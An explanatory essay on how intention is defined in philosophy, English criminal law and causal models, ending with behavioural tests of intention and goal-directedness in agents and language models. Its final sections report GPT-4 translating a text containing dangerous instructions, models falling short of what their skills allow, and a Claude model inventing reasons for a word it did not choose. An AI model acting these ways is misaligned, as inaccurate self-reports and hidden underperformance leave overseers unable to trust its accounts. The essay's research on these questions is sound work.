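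One reply is that the agent's own plan determines what the agent intends. John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle defend a strict version, in which an agent intends only what belongs to the proposal it adopts, however closely a harm is tied to that proposal. This view corresponds to the diagram with the most nodes. It is consistent, but it seems to allow the cavers their excuse.

Causal modelling offers a partial answer. Philosophers of causation such as James Woodward hold that it should be possible to set each variable in a model independently of the others. No intervention could leave the fat man in pieces and alive, so "blown to pieces" and "dead" should not have separate nodes. A plane could explode without killing anyone if everybody had parachuted out a minute earlier, so the explosion and the deaths can have separate nodes, and the owner's plea stands as far as direct intent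 goes.

This does not help with a harder case from Jonathan Bennett. A bomber attacks a city in order to make the enemy despair and surrender. Bennett observed that the bomber does not strictly need the civilians to be dead. It would be enough if their bodies were in a state that made everyone believe they were dead until the war ended. Suppose that the diagram runs

bombing → deaths → belief → surrender.

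The deaths are then a means, because without them nobody would form the belief. But the bomber can insist on a different diagram, in which the bombing leaves bodies motionless, and the motionless bodies lead separately to death and to the belief. In this diagram, the deaths are on a side branch, like those on the plane. The rule about independent variables permits both diagrams, because someone could in principle revive a motionless body.

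In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent intended to involve the victims in something that would serve the agent's purpose. The answer is much less sensitive to extra nodes. Bennett's bomber needs something to happen to the civilians, whether or not that includes death, and the cavers need something to happen to the fat man. The plane owner needs nothing from his passengers, since the insurer would pay as much for an empty plane. Quinn's test distinguishes the bomber from the plane owner, though many people would hesitate to say that the owner's act is less serious.

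The choice between one node and two makes little difference in a murder trial. The owner directly intends the deaths if there is one node, and if there are two he still obliquely intends them, because they are certain given the explosion. In 2000 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could lawfully separate conjoined twins when the operation would certainly kill the weaker one. Two of the three judges reasoned from *Woollin* that the surgeons would intend her death, although their purpose was to save her sister. The third disagreed about intent, but all three held that the operation was lawful.

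Judges who find intent in such a case need another way to excuse the doctors. Ashton suggests double effect and the defence of necessity, both of which he places outside the theory of intent. Double effect fits ordinary surgery poorly, because the surgeon cuts the patient open as a means of reaching the tumour, and the doctrine in its usual form is strictest about harmful means. The patient's consent and the operation's aim of helping the patient better explain why nobody prosecutes the surgeon.

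### What people say about side effects

Lawyers and philosophers may draw distinctions that most people would not. The best-known evidence is Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The second story replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23 per cent of its readers said he had helped the environment intentionally.

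Both stories have the same influence diagram. One path runs from the decision through profit to the chairman's utility, and another runs from the decision to the environment and ends there. Under the removal and guarantee tests, the chairman does not intend to affect the environment in either story, while under Ashton's conditions he has oblique intent in both. No test that uses only the arrows, the probabilities and the agent's own utilities can reproduce the difference in people's answers, because the stories differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad by other people's standards.

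This is less damaging than it looks, because Knobe asked whether the chairman acted *intentionally*, and the formal definitions are about what an agent acted in order to achieve. When Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010) let people choose the most accurate description of the chairman's behaviour, most preferred to say that he had *knowingly* harmed the environment. The Model Penal Code draws a similar distinction between purpose and knowledge.

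People seem to find it harder to tell knowledge from recklessness. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues gave American participants short stories about harmful acts and asked how much punishment each act deserved. Participants distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct fairly well, but did not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct. In Ashton's terms, they agreed about what counts as an aim but were unsure where to put $C$, the lower boundary of knowledge.

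People may also apply these ideas to machines. The philosopher Markus Kneer and a colleague gave 513 participants a scenario in which an agent knowingly runs a risk of causing substantial harm. The agent was a human, a group or an AI system, depending on the version. Participants attributed similar states of mind to all three and blamed them to a similar degree.

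## Whose diagram counts, and what behaviour reveals

A modeller's diagram can be accurate and still misdescribe an agent's intentions, because the agent may have false beliefs. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew who means to kill his uncle runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. Ward and colleagues draw one diagram of the facts and another of the nephew's beliefs, in which the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

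Suppose that the nephew, instead of losing control of his car, could brake, but that braking would cause damage he values at −12. He values a stranger's death at −10 and his uncle's at 50. If both diagrams leave out the rest of the evening, driving on is worth −10 in his diagram and 50 in the accurate one. To apply the guarantee test, we look for what would make braking as good as driving on.

| What is guaranteed | Worth of braking in his own diagram | Worth of braking in the accurate diagram |
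|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −12 | −12 |
| The pedestrian's death | −22 | 38 |
| An undamaged car | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −10 | 50 |

In his own diagram, an undamaged car is enough by itself, so he intends only to spare the car. In the accurate diagram, only the undamaged car and his uncle's death together are enough, so he would count as intending both. But he can't have driven on in order to kill his uncle, because he didn't know his uncle was there.

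### Attempts that could not have succeeded

Suppose the plane owner from the earlier example unknowingly buys a fake bomb from the police and thinks it is reliable. In an accurate diagram, the bomb cannot explode, so planting it is worth 0. Shopping is worth 1, which makes it the better choice even with no outcome guaranteed, so the owner counts as intending nothing. In the diagram that reflects his own beliefs, planting the bomb is worth 90 and he intends to be paid.

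English law judges intent in an attempt by the facts as the defendant believed them. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which Ashton quotes, a person attempts an offence by doing something "more than merely preparatory" with intent to commit it. Section 1(2) allows a conviction even if the facts made the offence impossible, and section 1(3) treats a person as having the intent if they would have had it on the facts as they believed them. In *R v Jones* (2007), a man convicted of inciting a child under 13 to engage in sexual activity appealed because the "child" was an undercover policewoman, and the court dismissed his appeal.

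The same principle can help a defendant. In *R v Taaffe* (1984), a man imported cannabis, believing that it was currency and that importing currency was a crime. Importing currency was legal, so on the facts as he believed them he had done nothing illegal, and he escaped conviction. His diagram should include his mistaken belief about the package, because it affects what he was trying to bring in, but his mistake about the law does not make a lawful aim criminal.

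If intent is judged by the agent's own beliefs, a badly built algorithm with a wildly unrealistic model could intend crimes that it has no prospect of committing. Ashton suspects that the rules protecting mentally ill defendants have kept the stranger human cases out of court, and suggests that algorithms may need something similar to a diagnosis of mental illness.

### Foreseeable is not the same as likely

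Under Ashton's definition, a directly intended result must be foreseeable to the agent but need not be likely. Suppose the long-range assassin in his example believes he has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting, values the death at 100 and lowers his utility by 0.5 if he fires. Firing is then worth 0.5 and holding fire is worth 0. If the death were guaranteed whatever he did, but only in the settings where the shot would hit, holding fire would be worth 1 and he would prefer it, so he intends the death when he fires. He would still intend it at longer odds, as long as he still had enough reason to fire. If he thought the gun was unloaded, no setting he considered possible would contain a death by his shot, so he could not intend one.

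A result can also be foreseeable without being intended. Suppose the nephew thinks there is one chance in a million that the pedestrian is his uncle. Driving on is already better than braking by 2, and that possibility adds only about 0.00006 to its value, so he would have driven on without it.

The agent's own estimate is hard to establish when the agent is a person. Ashton notes that a defendant's denial is less believable the more obviously likely the result was, so in practice juries rely partly on what anyone would have foreseen. They can do this because people share a great deal of common sense, any piece of which a program might lack.

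### What an algorithm's own model is

Some programs contain an explicit model that an investigator can read. A delivery drone, for example, may store a map and a probability for each thing that could go wrong. But the stored estimates may be wrong. If the drone always puts the chance of injuring someone at zero, it never intends an injury, directly or obliquely. Ashton considers the possibility that an algorithm could learn such a model because the model helps it meet its objective. A court would then need an independent model of the world to show that the estimates were unreasonable, and the charge would be closer to recklessness or negligence.

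Other programs have no explicit model. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program may store one number for each action in each situation that estimates the total reward that will follow. A drone trained to keep its trips short could store −2.8 for setting off across the city and −3.4 for setting off around the no-fly zone. The drone can choose a route using these numbers, but neither number represents the zone.

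Ashton lists ten things that must be in place before anyone can speak of an agent's intentions:

- a world with a measurable state, part of which the agent knows;
- actions that the agent chooses and that can change the state;
- a definition of likelihood, for predicting new states;
- a definition of causation;
- workable models of how actions change states;
- results, meaning the states that the agent's actions cause;
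- a causal model of the agent's own, with which it can predict those results;
- an objective causal model that meets some accepted standard of accuracy;
- plans, meaning courses of action that are predictable before they begin, though they may depend on what happens;
- aims, meaning preferences about the future state of the world.

About half of these are conditions on the world or on the people judging the agent. The model-free drone clearly has aims, because it learns from rewards. Ashton thinks such programs also plan implicitly, since each stored number reflects the value of later states. But the drone seems to lack a causal model of its own. So on a strict reading it has no intentions, but a second drone that flies the same routes using a map does. Ashton does not resolve this.

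One possible solution is to infer the model from the program's behaviour. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it stays close to optimal when the environment changes. If that is right, a program can have a causal model even if nobody can find one in its memory.

### Changing the outcome and watching the policy

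Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition that doesn't mention the agent's beliefs or utilities. It relies on a *policy oracle*, $\Gamma$, a function that gives the policy the agent would adopt under any intervention on the diagram $\mathcal{M}$. If nobody intervenes, the agent adopts $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$. The observer then guarantees a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$, in chosen settings $W$, at the values they would have had under $\pi$. The agent behaviourally intends those values if

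$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_\pi|W})$$

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would change its policy.

An observer could apply this test to the plane owner without knowing that the payment is worth 100 to him. But the test works only if the owner knows about the guarantee. If the insurer secretly decides to pay whatever happens, the owner will still plant the bomb. The oracle therefore describes an agent that either knows about each change or relearns its policy after it.

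The definition covers many systems. A thermostat that switches off the heating when something else keeps the room warm would count as intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept this, and think the definition is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent.

Their equivalence theorem states that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions:

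1. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention.
2. The agent adopts its policy $\pi$ instead of the alternative $\hat\pi$ only if $\pi$ has strictly higher utility.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing what $\pi$ would have produced anyway doesn't change the worth of $\pi$. Suppose the agent switches to $\hat\pi$ after the guarantee. If $\pi$ were still strictly better, switching would not be optimal, which contradicts the first assumption. So $\hat\pi$ must now be at least as good, as subjective intention requires. Conversely, suppose the guarantee makes $\hat\pi$ at least as good. If $\hat\pi$ is better, an optimal agent switches. If the two are equal, it switches by the second assumption.

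Without the first assumption, the equivalence fails in both directions. An owner who loses his nerve whenever his insurer writes to him might go shopping after any letter, even one guaranteeing something he doesn't care about. He would then behaviourally intend an outcome that gave him no reason to act. A more stubborn owner might plant the bomb even after learning that he will be paid regardless, and the behavioural test would miss his original aim.

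The second assumption matters when the guarantee produces an exact tie. Suppose the owner cares only about the payment. Once it is guaranteed, planting and shopping are both worth 100. An owner who keeps planting out of habit still behaves optimally, but the behavioural test no longer detects his only reason for acting. Such ties arise in Ward and colleagues' recommender example, where every policy is equally good once the user is certain to watch.

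The second assumption cannot hold for every pair of policies when two policies tie for best, because the agent has to adopt one of them. The proof in the appendix uses a more workable version, in which $\hat\pi$ is a baseline that the agent leaves only for a gain. If the baseline is always to recommend comedy, the recommender can leave it to show addictive content. But the recommender would never show addictive content if its baseline were to match the user's preference, because matching does just as well.

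### CoinRun and GPT-4

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to existing systems. The first was a pair of agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that an agent trained this way learns to run to the end and ignores coins placed elsewhere. An agent trained with the coin in many different places learns to go to the coin.

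Placing the coin directly in front of the agent nearly guarantees that the agent gets it. The first agent still runs to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second agent no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They acknowledge that checking every minimal set is infeasible here. The first result shows only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for running to the end. An agent that wanted both to get the coin and to reach the end of the level could behave the same way, like the owner with two insurance policies.

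The second system was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers "intervened" by rewording the prompt, and treated a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. In one case, a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin if they weren't allergic. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

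In another case, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already contained "banana", but continued when the message contained "apple" instead. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it, as one would expect if "monkey" was a means to "banana".

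Another case shows how the method can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a foreign-language text containing dangerous instructions, and it complied. When the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described, it refused. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to give the user that knowledge, because it refused once the user said they already had it.

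Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may have recognised the danger only when the added sentence named the subject of the text, in which case it was in the nephew's position when it made the translation. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case, they think it may have given the user the knowledge intentionally. One reply to each prompt is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

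As a control, the researchers could add a sentence that names the subject without implying that the user already has the knowledge. If GPT-4 also refused then, its refusal would not be evidence that it had been trying to inform the user.

Controls also show how often a reply changes for no relevant reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model at 240 points as it reasoned about its next move on a grid. At each point they tried three added sentences separately and made the model choose a move after each, in 720 tests. One sentence endorsed the move the model currently favoured, another endorsed its second choice, and a neutral one named no move. The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases. That rate may not carry over to other models or tasks, but it suggests that a single changed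 reply is weak evidence of intention.

### Measuring an agent against the best and worst policies

Investigators can also leave the outcome alone and compare the agent's policy with others. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For a state $s$, let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that the agent's policy eventually leads to the event in question, and let $P_{\min}(s)$ and $P_{\max}(s)$ be the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set could achieve. They define the *scope of agency* $\sigma$ and the *intention-quotient* $\rho$ as

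$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s), \qquad \rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}.$$

The scope of agency measures how much the agent could affect the chance of the event. The quotient is 1 if the agent made the event as likely as it could and 0 if it made it as unlikely as it could. For a whole sequence of states $\tau$, the scope is the average over the states, and the quotient is an average that gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence:

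$$\rho_\pi(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)\,\rho_\pi(s)}{\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)}.$$

In their worked case, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road was slippery, and a parked truck had blocked the car's view. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the scope is at least 0.5. The comparison set leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. On the actual sequence, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, so there was too little evidence either way.

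The method then generates variations on the accident. Cano Córdoba and colleagues changed where and how badly the road was slippery, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope reached 0.50, so they concluded that the car's behaviour showed evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian. They also compared three driving policies:

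| Policy | Scenarios analysed | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The variations usefully show how the car behaves in general, but it still had little influence over the real accident. The requirement of influence also conflicts with the rule about unlikely results. The owner of the bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding makes an explosion as likely as he can, so his quotient is 1, but his scope is only 0.015. The method would produce evidence against him only if an investigator imagined him with bombs more likely to explode.

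The method also can't distinguish aims from side effects. With a reliable bomb, the payment and the deaths are both certain if the owner plants it and impossible if he doesn't, so both outcomes have a quotient and a scope of 1. By this measure, there is as much evidence that he intended to kill the passengers as that he intended to be paid. The guarantee test does distinguish these two outcomes.

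Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method gives only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it leaves out the agent's beliefs. A car whose sensors mistake pedestrians for shadows could have a high quotient without any aim to hit them. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment. *Towards Responsible AI* later extended both measures from reaching a set of states to satisfying any condition that a logical formula can express.

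### Tests on language models since 2025

A similar fraction can show whether a language model is trying to do what its prompt asks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R$ is the score on the task, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c$ ranges over policies with the same capabilities as the model. The top of the scale is thus what the model could have achieved with its own skills, whereas in the car case it was what any policy could have achieved. If random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, a model's skills would allow 18 cm and it builds one of 17 cm, its goal-directedness is two thirds.

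The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with each of three numbers of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using approximate measurements that it could repeat. They estimated its capability by testing its measuring separately and simulating how well it would do with errors of that size. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. None was fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

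Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its skills allowed. These results count against treating such models as robustly optimal, which the equivalence theorem requires. But the researchers tested only how well the model pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its output short.

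Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the task in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, navigate a grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In a third version, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

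In most runs, then, the model treated the key as a means and ignored it when there was nothing to unlock. The researchers suspect that in the remaining runs it was following an association from its training, where keys usually mean progress in a game. A test based only on changes in behaviour would detect the instrumental use of the key but could miss the influence of this association.

They also tried to recover the model's own diagram by training a separate classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. Like the nephew, the model may often have acted sensibly on a mistaken picture of the world. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and more than one can be optimal. Overall, the real grid also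 predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did.

Finding a map inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to move the goal or the agent, its choices changed only if they altered all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test on Llama and Gemma models. The researchers strengthened the internal representation of the belief the model had not acted on, and concluded that beliefs causally drive the choice of action.

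Asking a model what it intended is less reliable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had intended it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when the researchers also inserted the corresponding concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it claimed it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason.
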